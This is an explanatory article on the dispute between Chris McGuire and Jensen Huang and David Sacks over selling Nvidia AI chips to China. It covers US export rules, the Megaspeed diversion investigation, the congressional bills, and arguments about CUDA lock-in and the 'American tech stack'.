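# Chris McGuire's disagreement with Jensen Huang and David Sacks over the "American tech stack"

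## Who is arguing, and what is the dispute about?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chip company Nvidia, and David Sacks, an investor who advised President Donald Trump on artificial intelligence, have argued for selling AI chips to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official now at the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, argues for selling none. All three want the world's AI to run on American technology, but they disagree on whether sales to China help or hurt that goal.

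McGuire spent more than a decade as a career official. From 2022 to 2024 he was deputy senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy across departments. He joined the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) in late 2025. CFR's profile, *Chris McGuire*, credits him with having "crafted and implemented" the Biden administration's export controls on semiconductors. He is therefore defending rules he helped design, so he knows how they work, and his reputation depends partly on whether they worked. He now favors stricter controls. The Biden rules let Nvidia sell China a weakened chip, but McGuire's *The New AI Chip Export Policy to China* recommends "denying the export of all AI chips to China".

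Huang has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells the chips. In *Nvidia, China, and Chip Export Controls*, a November 2026 podcast episode from the Council on Foreign Relations, host Rebecca Patterson put the company's market value at about $5.7 trillion in October. It had fallen to $3.8 trillion by mid-November, after Huang resigned. He returned to the job before the end of the month. Nvidia tells investors to expect no revenue from China, yet it took in $2.4 billion there last quarter from less advanced chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*.

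Sacks made his case from inside the government. Trump picked him in December 2024 as his AI and cryptocurrency "czar", an informal title for a White House adviser who coordinates policy on one subject. Sacks no longer holds the title, and in October 2026 Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, as AI czar (Duster, *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, 2026). Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the Revolving Door Project accuses him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) of steering policy to benefit an industry in which he has extensive investments. The group campaigns against corporate influence in government and is openly hostile to him. Sacks has denied any conflict of interest.

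### Chips, compute and the "stack"

A large AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers using a vast quantity of text or images, and running the model uses them to produce an answer. Both tasks consist mostly of multiplication and addition. An AI chip does thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time, and developers link tens of thousands of AI chips together in data centers.

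Compute, the total calculating power available, is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the performance of each. A developer with more of it can train bigger models, try more experiments and serve more customers. A country with weaker chips can make up some of the difference by using more of them, though this takes more electricity and more wiring to connect them. So the argument over China is as much about the number of chips as about the quality of each one.

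American export rules measure a chip's speed by its total processing performance, or TPP. This is the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. It can do twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP, so a designer gains nothing under the rules by choosing a shorter format.

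Memory bandwidth, in gigabytes per second, measures how fast data moves between the processor and its memory. It matters most for running models, because the chip has to fetch the parameters again for each small piece of text it produces and often sits idle until they arrive. The fastest memory, high-bandwidth memory (HBM), is made of chips stacked beside the processor. Nvidia's H20, a chip it weakened for the Chinese market, shows why TPP and bandwidth need separate limits. It has about a seventh of the H200's TPP but more than four-fifths of its bandwidth, so it is poor for training but rather good for running models.

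Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) comes from the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung. In China, Huawei designs the Ascend AI chips, and SMIC is the leading chip manufacturer. TSMC and SMIC both print circuits with machines from the Dutch company ASML, so besides restricting finished chips, Washington can press for restrictions on the equipment China needs to make its own.

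The "stack" in this debate is the set of technology layers that AI products rest on. Chips are at the bottom, followed by the cloud (data centers whose owners rent out compute), the models, and the applications that people use. Huang wants the world's AI infrastructure "built on American technology". He and McGuire disagree, among other things, about whether a Chinese model running on an Nvidia chip fits that description.

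### The rules since 2022

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls, first restricted advanced AI chips for China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with versions that fell just under the limits. A year later the Bureau tightened the limits and extended them to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes the period as one of steady expansion "in fits and starts". For example, the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule.

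The administration reversed its policy on China itself twice in 2025. In April it told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell the H20, which stopped the sales, and in July it promised to grant the licenses. Then on December 8 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far stronger chip and the best of the generation before Blackwell, Nvidia's current line.

The Commerce Department turned that announcement into a regulation on January 13, 2026. Its ceilings are a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second, which admit the H200 and a comparable chip from Nvidia's rival AMD and exclude Blackwell. By McGuire's reckoning this raised the permitted performance thirteenfold. An exporter still needs a license, and several conditions apply:

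- For each product, shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will delay no American order and will divert no manufacturing capacity from American buyers.
- The exporter must certify that the chips will not serve military, intelligence or weapons purposes, and that the buyer screens its own users.
- The Bureau will normally refuse licenses for Chinese-owned data centers outside China.

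McGuire objects that the rule acknowledges the security risk but permits the sales anyway. Nvidia had sold about two million H200s in the United States, so the cap would allow sales of about one million to China. He estimates that these would raise the compute China installs in 2026 by 250 percent over what its own chips would supply. He also doubts the certifications, because the Commerce Department has little ability to prove that a promise about end users is false. The most likely buyers are cloud companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which have documented ties to the Chinese military and security services. He predicted that the rule would block most exports if it were read faithfully, and that a loose reading would address none of the concerns behind the controls.

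The Bureau's actions fall somewhere in between. Records that a House committee released in November 2026 show licenses for 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips, about a quarter of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to send, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The committee pointed out that both companies are on the Defense Department's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Nobody has established how many of the licensed chips arrived, and Faisal reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200s it had licenses for.

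The most recent rule, which the Bureau filed on November 16, 2026 and put into force three days later, tightens the controls instead. Exporters now need a license to send advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer is American-owned. The rule also covers renting chips. Until November, the controls mostly dealt with where the hardware went, so a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could still use one over the internet, from a data center in another country. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that the chips are going to a data center that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster. That equals about 760 H200s, a small fraction of a modern AI data center. Operators already above that threshold have 90 days to get a license.

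The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced the rule and restated the government's commitment to "promoting the global adoption of American technology". So the administration has not given up the goal that Huang and Sacks appeal to. McGuire called the rule a positive step.

Congress had passed nothing further by December 5, 2026, but it was close. The vehicle is the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each approved a version by mid-October, as Cooper and Burke (2026) set out in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*. On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach three measures on chips, and his was the last approval that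 their sponsors needed:

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips |
| Chip Security Act | Have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad |
| MATCH Act | Restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment, including ASML's |

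McGuire expects all three bills to pass by the end of the year. They would stop short of what he recommends, because the H200 could still be licensed case by case. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to keep a similar measure, the Gain AI Act, out of the defense bill.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Part of the momentum in Congress comes from a suspected case of diversion, which means sending a legally exported product on to a buyer who is not allowed to have it. The case concerns Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore that bought very large numbers of Nvidia chips. American officials began investigating it in 2024 and inspected its premises with local police in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation, and American authorities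 say Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

The fullest public case against Megaspeed rests on reporting by the *New York Times*, which McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* puts in chronological order. In the autumn of 2023, Washington extended its export controls to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. Three weeks later, ownership of Megaspeed passed from an executive's holding entity to a newly formed Singaporean one, and four days after that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. It had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then committed to being its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars and spent billions on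 chips, which suppliers could ship without a license because the buyer was Singaporean on paper. Chips reportedly kept arriving from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. McGuire suspects that Aivres, the American affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker, supplied them. Companies can sell to Aivres without a license because the controls do not cover Chinese firms inside the United States.

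The sequence of events is suggestive but circumstantial. Many young cloud companies have started with little money and borrowed against one large customer's contract. If Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company, selling to it required a license even if every chip stayed in Southeast Asia. If it was truly Singaporean, the offense would be moving the chips to China. The legality of renting them to Alibaba from abroad is less clear. McGuire calls such rental a loophole that the November rule closed, while Morrison Foerster describes the Bureau's current position on the legality of past arrangements as "contestable".

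Megaspeed denies all the allegations. According to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026), the company has said since December 2025 that inspections by American and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers, and Nvidia has said that the diversion claims were "thoroughly investigated and debunked". Nvidia's statement is hard to reconcile with its decision to stop supplying Megaspeed, although it may have done so out of caution alone.

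Huang was more guarded when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Scott (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export controls. In his prepared text, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he wrote that he believed Nvidia had sold no restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them or would do so, and that he "did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China". These statements describe what he and the company believed and don't establish what happened to the chips. He acknowledged that recent press reports raised further questions and promised to cooperate with any inquiry. He also said that no company could stop smuggling alone, and listed what Nvidia was doing about it: a chief compliance officer, a board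 committee on export controls, and software called Fleet Intelligence that helps detect diverted chips.

Two days later McGuire published his response. He wrote that the main purpose of the hearings was to find out how many chips had reached China or Chinese front companies, and that Huang "could not, or would not" give the number. He left it to investigators to determine whether Nvidia knew anything about Megaspeed's ownership or conduct. At the least, he saw "a massive compliance failure" and a warning against relying on companies that profit from exports to enforce export controls. He wants the government to examine the records of Nvidia and all its customers to establish how many chips went to which data centers. The count also matters to his own case, because if many chips reached China, the controls would have done less to hold it back than their designers hoped.

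Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct its own "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The Senate committee has asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, whose department grants the licenses, to appear on December 17, and has authorized a subpoena in case he declines.

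## Why do Huang and Sacks want to sell chips to China?

Huang and Sacks both assume that Chinese companies will build powerful AI with or without American chips. If so, Washington can affect which chips they use but can't stop them, and both men would rather they used Nvidia's. On December 16, 2025, eight days after Trump approved H200 sales to China, Sacks told the radio host Hugh Hewitt that selling China older chips "takes market share away from their national champion, Huawei" (*David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI*, 2025).

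### Software, customers and scale

Their case begins with CUDA, the software that programmers use to run calculations on Nvidia's chips. Few AI developers write CUDA code themselves. They work in a framework such as PyTorch, which runs each operation through libraries that Nvidia's engineers have spent years tuning. A team that moves to Huawei's Ascend chips has to switch to Huawei's libraries, rewrite any operations these lack, track down new bugs and check that its models still train as well as before. Much of what its engineers know about making programs run fast no longer applies. CUDA also becomes more useful as more people use it, because developers publish tools and report faults.

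Sacks told Hewitt that China has several hundred thousand AI developers and that they would rather stay with Nvidia. Huang made the same point in April 2026 in an argument about China with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that half the world's AI developers are in China, and he compared CUDA to x86 and ARM, the chip designs that most personal computers and phones run on. "These ecosystems are hard to replace," he said. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had put it more crudely in July 2025, when he spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

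Under a ban, Chinese developers could no longer stay with Nvidia. They would "start writing software for the Huawei stack", as Sacks put it, and their tools and bug reports would improve Huawei's software instead of CUDA.

Keeping Nvidia out of China would also bring Huawei money. China is the world's second-largest market for chips, and without Nvidia, Huawei could count on much of it. Steady orders would pay for research and let Huawei spread the cost of each design over more chips. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, argued that Nvidia's sales deprive Huawei of revenue and so slow its progress, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He was replying to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said that the sales defeat their own purpose by improving Chinese models. But if Huawei can already sell every chip it can make,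 Nvidia's sales take little revenue from it.

Sacks told Hewitt that once Huawei reaches a large enough scale at home, it will "export chips at low cost all over the world". This matters to him because he judges the AI race by global market share. He would say that America had lost if Huawei chips and DeepSeek models had 80 percent of the world market in five years.

Sales to China would also help pay for Nvidia's research. In May 2025 Huang told investors that the Chinese AI market was worth $50 billion and was "effectively closed to US industry". Sales have since reopened, but H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). The revenue argument is therefore about a market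 Nvidia hopes to win back, since current sales hardly affect what it can spend on research.

### The 5G comparison and Chinese open models

Huang's favorite precedent is telecommunications. "We cannot make the same mistake we made with 5G," he told two House committees on December 1, 2026, in prepared remarks quoted by EconoTimes. Huawei is the largest seller of equipment for 5G mobile networks, and no American company offers a comparable range. In the interview with Patel, Huang said policies like today's chip controls had left the American industry "policied out of basically the world". He fears that a protected home market would let Huawei repeat its 5G success in AI, gaining scale and then setting the standards other countries adopt.

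The comparison fits Huawei's rise better than America's decline. Huawei grew large at home and then undercut its competitors abroad. But export controls had little to do with America's decline. Lucent, the leading American manufacturer, never recovered from the telecommunications crash of 2001 and merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006, more than a decade before Washington imposed its main restrictions on Huawei.

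Huang also worries about open models, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. He says that China contributes more of these models than any other country, and that most of them still run best on Nvidia chips. When engineers design a model, they choose the number formats, the use of memory and the division of work between chips to suit the hardware they have. If DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, designed its models around Huawei's Ascend chips, they would still run on Nvidia's, but less efficiently until someone adapted them. A company in India or the Middle East that downloaded one would get the best results straight away by buying from Huawei, so popular Chinese models would help to sell Chinese chips. Huang told Patel that DeepSeek coming out first on Huawei would be "a horrible outcome for our nation".

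Huang also described a wider split that he wants to avoid, in which open models run only on foreign technology and the American stack is left with the closed ones. Patel doubted that open models would stay tied to foreign technology, because Nvidia has excellent engineers who could adapt any of them. Huang conceded that adaptation is possible when he answered, "We're going to do our best." But Nvidia would have to repeat the work for each important model, and customers might not wait for it.

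### How far behind they think China is

Sacks estimated in mid-2025 that China was about two years behind in chip design, TechSpot reported. Huang rejected that kind of estimate on the BG2 podcast in late September: "Is it two years? Three years? Come on. They're nanoseconds behind us" (quoted in Windows Central's *They're nanoseconds behind us*). He was speaking figuratively while arguing that Nvidia should be allowed to compete, and he gave no measurement.

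The following month he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 percent to zero, and added, "I can't imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea" (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). The drop shows how much business Nvidia lost, but it is weak evidence of Huawei's strength, since Nvidia's share would collapse under a ban no matter how good the Chinese alternatives were. The zero is also out of date, because Nvidia has since shipped some H200s under license.

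Huang told Patel that China's lag in chip manufacturing matters less than people suppose. The most advanced process that Chinese factories use in volume is called 7-nanometer, while TSMC has moved on to 3-nanometer. A smaller number generally means more transistors in the same area and less electricity for each calculation. By Huang's account, Blackwell performs 50 times as well as Hopper, the generation that includes the H200, but better transistors account for an improvement of only about 75 percent. The rest comes from chip design, the connections between chips, and software. China also has abundant electricity, so it can tolerate inefficient chips and use more of them. When Patel pointed out that Huawei's 910C has between a third and a half of the H200's performance, Huang replied, "They use twice as many." He said that Huawei had just had a record year and had shipped "millions" of chips.

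These claims also help Huang play down the danger of selling. Patel had asked whether Nvidia's chips would help China sooner build a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which had found thousands of serious security flaws in widely used software. Huang replied that the kind and amount of compute behind Mythos was "abundantly available in China", so further sales would not carry China over any threshold. Patel answered that there was no threshold, because any extra compute helps and a million automated hackers are more dangerous than a thousand.

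Huang then weakened his own argument by saying that the United States has a hundred times as much compute as anywhere else. If that were true, the roughly one million H200s that January's rule could let in would greatly increase China's supply of compute.

### Which chips each man would sell

Neither man proposes to sell China everything. Sacks called himself "a China hawk" in Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Czar David Sacks Rebuffs Criticism of China Stance* (2025), and he draws the line by the quality of the chip. In July 2025 he opposed selling China the best chips but defended selling the H20, which he called a "deprecated chip", according to Lowe's *US Shouldn't Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (2025). By December he was defending sales of the H200, which he described to Hewitt as a "lagging" chip. The H200 has about seven times the H20's TPP, so Sacks was applying the same principle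 to a far more powerful chip. He admitted that where to draw the line was "always going to be up for debate".

He has argued more forcefully for selling chips to the rest of the world. In Fox Business' *Trump's top tech expert warns US can't get complacent in AI competition*, he saw "good arguments" for keeping leading-edge chips from China, but warned that the United States would regret restricting sales elsewhere. These views are compatible with opposing the sale of the H200 to China.

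Huang cares more about who gets chips first and who gets the most. He told the Senate committee that America should always have the most advanced chips first and more of them than any other country. That doesn't rule out selling any particular chip to China after American customers have had a chance to buy it. When Patel pressed him, he said the newest chips should be plentiful in the United States, and named Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin. He also insisted that "nobody's advocating all or nothing".

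Both positions allow sales of more advanced chips over time. When Vera Rubin becomes Nvidia's best chip, Blackwell will be a generation old, and Sacks's argument for selling lagging chips could apply to it.

Huang hasn't abandoned the case for sales to China since he returned to Nvidia. In his House interview, he accepted that national security must set some boundaries, then added, "Within those boundaries, I believe America is stronger when U.S. companies compete", according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia has been more cautious than Huang, and announced that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China during the 11 days he was out of the job. In his written statement to the Senate two days after the House interview, Huang didn't ask for sales to China. He wrote that until recently he "did not see clearly enough" Nvidia's place in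 geopolitics, and promised stronger security.

People who don't sell chips make similar arguments. Milton Mueller, who directs a research group called the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* (November 2026) that the controls help Beijing move Chinese companies from Nvidia to domestic suppliers, as it already wants to do. He points to the $47 billion state fund for semiconductors that China launched in May 2024. The fund is awkward for his argument, because although it came after the first American controls on AI chips, it was the third of its kind, and the first dates from 2014. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before Washington restricted Nvidia, and may keep building one whatever Nvidia is allowed to sell. Mueller also thinks that controls on compute can't work without spreading to more and more of the digital economy, and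 November's rule on renting chips fits that prediction.

### If Huawei is nearly level, what can sales still do?

Patel thought Huang was making two conflicting claims, that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are much better, and that China would do just as well without Nvidia's chips. Huang replied that when nothing better is on offer, "you'll take the only choice you have".

His answer makes sense if Huawei's chips are good enough to use but are still most developers' second choice. Nvidia's advantage would then be mainly in software. Huang said that his chips are better "because it's easier to program" them, and that advantage could last even if Huawei's hardware caught up. Huawei needs many developers working on its chips to improve its software, and it needs large orders to bring down its costs. Every Chinese company that stays with Nvidia leaves Huawei with fewer developers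 and fewer orders. On this view, software habits and scale matter more than chip quality, so Nvidia's sales to China could hold Huawei back even when the two companies' hardware is nearly equal.

Patel countered that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China for years, and strong Chinese competitors grew up anyway. Huang replied that programmers can't switch chips as easily as drivers switch cars. Patel said that American AI companies do switch between chips, and that Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's and Google's chips as well as Nvidia's. Huang said that this took a lot of work. Large companies can do that work, so CUDA probably has its weakest hold on the customers who buy the most chips, including Alibaba and Tencent.

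The strategy also has a time limit. Huang told Patel that the controls had already sped up China's chip industry and turned its developers toward domestic designs, though he thought it was "not too late" to reverse this. He acknowledged that the attempt would give China compute: "And of course we're going to send them compute. So what?" Once enough Chinese software runs well on Ascend chips, selling to China would still give it compute, but its developers would no longer need Nvidia.

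## Would chip sales keep China on American technology?

McGuire answered Sacks's argument on December 9, 2025, the day after Trump approved H200 sales to China, at a press briefing transcribed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race*. The moderator, Adam Segal, summed up Sacks's position as a wish to "flood the zone" with American technology. McGuire called that "completely the right approach", but said the American stack "means U.S. chips on U.S. cloud running U.S. models", not just chips.

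By that definition, an Nvidia chip sold to Alibaba gives the United States only the bottom layer. Alibaba owns the cloud, and the models running on it are Chinese. McGuire expected Chinese cloud companies to use such chips in data centers around the world, offering good-enough service at a lower price than their American rivals. A complete Chinese stack would be DeepSeek's models running on Huawei chips in Alibaba's cloud. China wasn't exporting that yet, he said, but American chips could help Chinese companies compete in the upper layers in the meantime.

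January's rule blocks part of this route, because the Commerce Department will normally refuse licenses for Chinese-owned data centers abroad. But a data center in China can serve foreign customers over the internet, and anyone can download an open model that a Chinese company trained on Nvidia chips. Alibaba could also keep its Nvidia chips in China and put Huawei chips in its foreign data centers.

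McGuire's definition overlaps with Sacks's. Sacks said he would count it as a defeat if Huawei chips and DeepSeek models took most of the world market, so he cares about models too. Selling Nvidia chips to China might reduce Huawei's share, but the chips would help DeepSeek build better models.

Sacks could best reply that customers can change models much more easily than chips. A company that uses DeepSeek this year can switch to an American open model next year, while one that has written its software for Ascend chips would have to redo much of it to leave Huawei. If so, it makes sense to hold the chip layer first and compete for the others later. Rush Doshi, another of the CFR experts at the briefing, thought chips were the wrong layer to sell. He compared the idea to wanting the nuclear revolution to run on "the American uranium stack". He argued that China lacks compute but already has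 the engineers, the electricity and the factories that make the devices AI will run on.

### American companies that use Chinese models

Companies in the United States already combine American and Chinese layers of the stack. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies were adopting Chinese open models because the models were cheap, easy to customize and effective. Their examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*.

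An American company that runs one of these models in an American data center almost certainly runs it on American chips, so American model developers lose a customer while Nvidia does not. This supports McGuire's definition, since America's lead in chips has not protected its model developers.

The popularity of Chinese models in the United States gives less support to McGuire's proposed ban. Chinese developers built these models while Washington was restricting their access to chips, although some rented or smuggled chips they couldn't buy. More compute would probably have made the models better, but they reached the American market without it. Huang can also use the example, because the more popular Chinese models become, the more it matters whether their developers design them for Nvidia's chips or Huawei's.

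### Would Nvidia's chips replace Huawei's or add to them?

Huang and Sacks want Nvidia's sales to take customers and developers away from Huawei. McGuire said in autumn 2025, in the ChinaTalk podcast episode *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, that China would not make enough chips to meet its own demand for AI. If he is right, Beijing can ensure that every Huawei Ascend chip is sold and let companies buy Nvidia chips to meet the remaining demand. Huawei would then lose no sales to Nvidia.

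CUDA partly supports Huang's argument, since lock-in would delay the move to Huawei but not prevent it. Even if Huawei sells every chip it makes, engineers who also have Nvidia chips may write software for those first, and Huawei's software would then improve more slowly. But large Chinese companies would probably own both kinds of chip and pay engineers to support both. They could then move more of their computing to Huawei's Ascend chips whenever Huawei could supply them.

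The length of the delay would depend partly on Beijing. Jessica Brandt, a CFR expert on technology and national security, said at the briefing that no arrangement for supplying chips would stop China's drive for self-sufficiency. She said Beijing chose that path long ago for strategic rather than economic reasons. Michael Horowitz, a CFR fellow and University of Pennsylvania professor, added that trying to drive out Chinese producers with American exports had "failed in every other economic product category" for two or three decades.

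China has spent decades trying to build its own airliners and still buys most of them from Boeing and Airbus, so "every" is too strong. McGuire himself thinks chips are a special case. He told ChinaTalk that they are "the single hardest thing on earth" for China to make on its own, because it can't get the machines it needs.

Huang also thinks chips are unlike other products, but his reason is that programmers find it hard to switch. The two explanations lead to opposite policies. If a shortage of machines holds Huawei back, a ban on Nvidia's chips does little to help it, because extra orders and developers can't make its factories produce more. But if Huawei mainly lacks customers and good software, a ban helps it by providing both.

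### Renting chips instead of selling them

If relations between the two countries worsened, Washington could stop further shipments but couldn't recall chips already sold. Brandt therefore suggested that an administration set on supplying China should rent it compute. Renting would keep two of McGuire's three layers American, while a sale keeps one. The owner can cut off a tenant at any time, and each renewal is a chance to negotiate. A tenant also has more trouble passing the compute on to someone else unnoticed. American companies would earn money from both the chips and the cloud service.

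Sellers have some leverage as well. Nvidia's customers want software updates now and better chips in a few years, so a cutoff would hurt them eventually. But the threat of a cutoff also discourages customers from becoming dependent on Nvidia. Washington's reversals on the H20 in 2025 gave Chinese companies good reason to keep a second supplier. Horowitz said that China's military would not rely exclusively on American chips when the administration could reverse its policy. The same caution applies to renting chips, perhaps more strongly, because the owner can cut off access overnight.

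Opinion in Washington then moved against renting. In April 2026 the chairmen of the House Intelligence and Foreign Affairs committees accused China of trying to win through "smuggling, distillation, and remote access of U.S. technology" and called for closing the loopholes (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026). Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers. McGuire likewise welcomed November's limits on renting.

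McGuire and Brandt can both be right, because Brandt was comparing renting with selling, while McGuire was comparing renting with supplying nothing. But if China can neither buy the chips nor rent many of them, American companies have little of a full stack left to offer it. November's limit still leaves room for modest projects. American developers could sell access to their models, but that also raises the worry about distillation, since a Chinese customer could use the models' answers to train a competing model.

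McGuire's full stack is therefore an offer to countries other than China. He would give up the Chinese market, at least for AI chips, and accept that developers there will learn to use Huawei's chips. Huang objects that what those developers build will spread outside China. McGuire is betting that they will have less to spread abroad if they have less compute.

### Exaggeration and the allies

McGuire also objects to how the government decides which chips to allow. He told ChinaTalk that the Biden administration set a fixed limit on the chips companies could sell. Once officials began to accept sales of chips slightly better than China's best, every claim about Huawei's progress became an argument for selling stronger ones. He called this a "perverse" incentive to exaggerate both the quality and the number of Chinese chips.

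The rule that followed in January 2026 sets numerical ceilings that aren't tied to Huawei's latest product, so exaggerating what Huawei can do can't directly win a license, but it can still influence where officials set the next ceiling. An incentive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and McGuire has the opposite incentive, because the controls he helped design look more successful if Huawei is far behind. The only way to correct for these incentives is to check both men's figures against evidence from people with no stake in the answer.

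McGuire's argument about allies draws on his time in government. When American officials asked other countries to stop selling China chipmaking machines, the allies wanted to know why they should give up the business if China could then buy finished chips from American companies. The United States restricted its own companies first, in October 2022, and the allied agreements followed. McGuire thinks that selling China the H200 revives the allies' objection. The terms of the sales strengthen it, because Trump said the American government would take 25 percent. The Netherlands, home of the machine maker ASML, could reasonably ask why it should lose revenue while the United States collects a share.

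McGuire himself raised the main counterargument, that Dutch machines contain so much American technology that Washington could restrict their export whatever the Dutch government decided. He warned that doing so might be very unpopular with allies and hard to reconcile with American chip sales.

The decision to sell the H200 hasn't stopped Congress from seeking tighter controls on chipmaking tools. In April 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the MATCH Act, as it announced in *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026). According to McGuire, the bill would ban exports to China of all ASML's deep ultraviolet immersion machines, which China's most advanced factories depend on. But the H200 decision may have made such controls harder to obtain by persuasion, which was the risk McGuire described.

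### What happened when China could buy

Both sides' theories depend on Beijing letting its companies buy the chips, which it has often refused to do. After Washington allowed sales of the H20 in July 2025, Beijing blocked imports. When Trump approved the H200, the press reported within a day that China would restrict purchases of it too.

Doshi saw the refusals partly as a negotiating tactic. He said Beijing turned down a chip it could do without, and Nvidia and other American companies, eager to sell, pressed Washington to allow a better one. In his words, China went from the H20 to the H200 "all on the power of no". He expected it to buy many H200s while making the process painful enough to win access to still better chips. Horowitz also suspected that Beijing was trying to get Blackwell chips.

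Doshi said Chinese officials were also worried that imports would damage their effort to make AI chips at home, a motive that fits Huang's case better. If he is right, Beijing believes in at least some of the lock-in that Huang and Sacks describe. But Beijing can also limit imports to prevent lock-in, so the strategy would work only as far as the Chinese government allowed.

Sales in 2026 were small and started late. The House committee counted nearly 900,000 chips approved from December 2025 to May 2026, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), a Reuters report. Besides Tencent and Alibaba, the buyers included the search company Baidu, with 43,000 chips, and the carmaker BYD, with 4,000. Inquisitr reported that on May 11, five months after Trump's announcement, the records still listed the shipments as "approved, not shipped".

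Some chips did arrive later. Nvidia took in $2.4 billion from China last quarter for H200s and related chips, about 2 percent of the $115.8 billion in total revenue it announced. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, less than a tenth of the number licensed. Customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for 9.5 percent of Nvidia's total revenue, according to Inquisitr, so most of what they paid was for other products or for chips installed elsewhere.

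The industry analyst Patrick Moorhead said sales were low because Beijing had not authorized the imports. His account counts against a simple version of Doshi's theory, in which China would buy freely once offered something it couldn't make. Beijing may have been holding out for Blackwell or protecting Huawei, and the low sales are consistent with either. If it was holding out, the tactic has stopped working, because Trump has kept Blackwell off the Chinese market and Congress is close to banning its sale there.

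Nvidia then halted shipments to China itself. Its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the halt on November 17, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026). Nvidia's share of new, licensed AI chip sales in China is therefore back to about zero. Its share of the computing that Chinese developers do must be higher, since they still have older Nvidia chips and have rented others abroad, but there is no reliable count.

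This episode doesn't show whether lock-in works, because developers' habits form over years and China had legal access to the H200 for only a few months, in small numbers. It does show that an American license doesn't guarantee a Chinese purchase, which is a serious problem for a strategy that depends on volume. It also makes McGuire's fear of a flood of H200s look less pressing, though Beijing could change its mind.

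### What McGuire concedes

The small volumes matter because McGuire sees the danger in putting large numbers of chips together. "One single H200 chip doesn't actually matter," he told the Council on Foreign Relations briefing, and he said sales in "reasonable numbers" would probably have less strategic effect. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, called the H200 shipments "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

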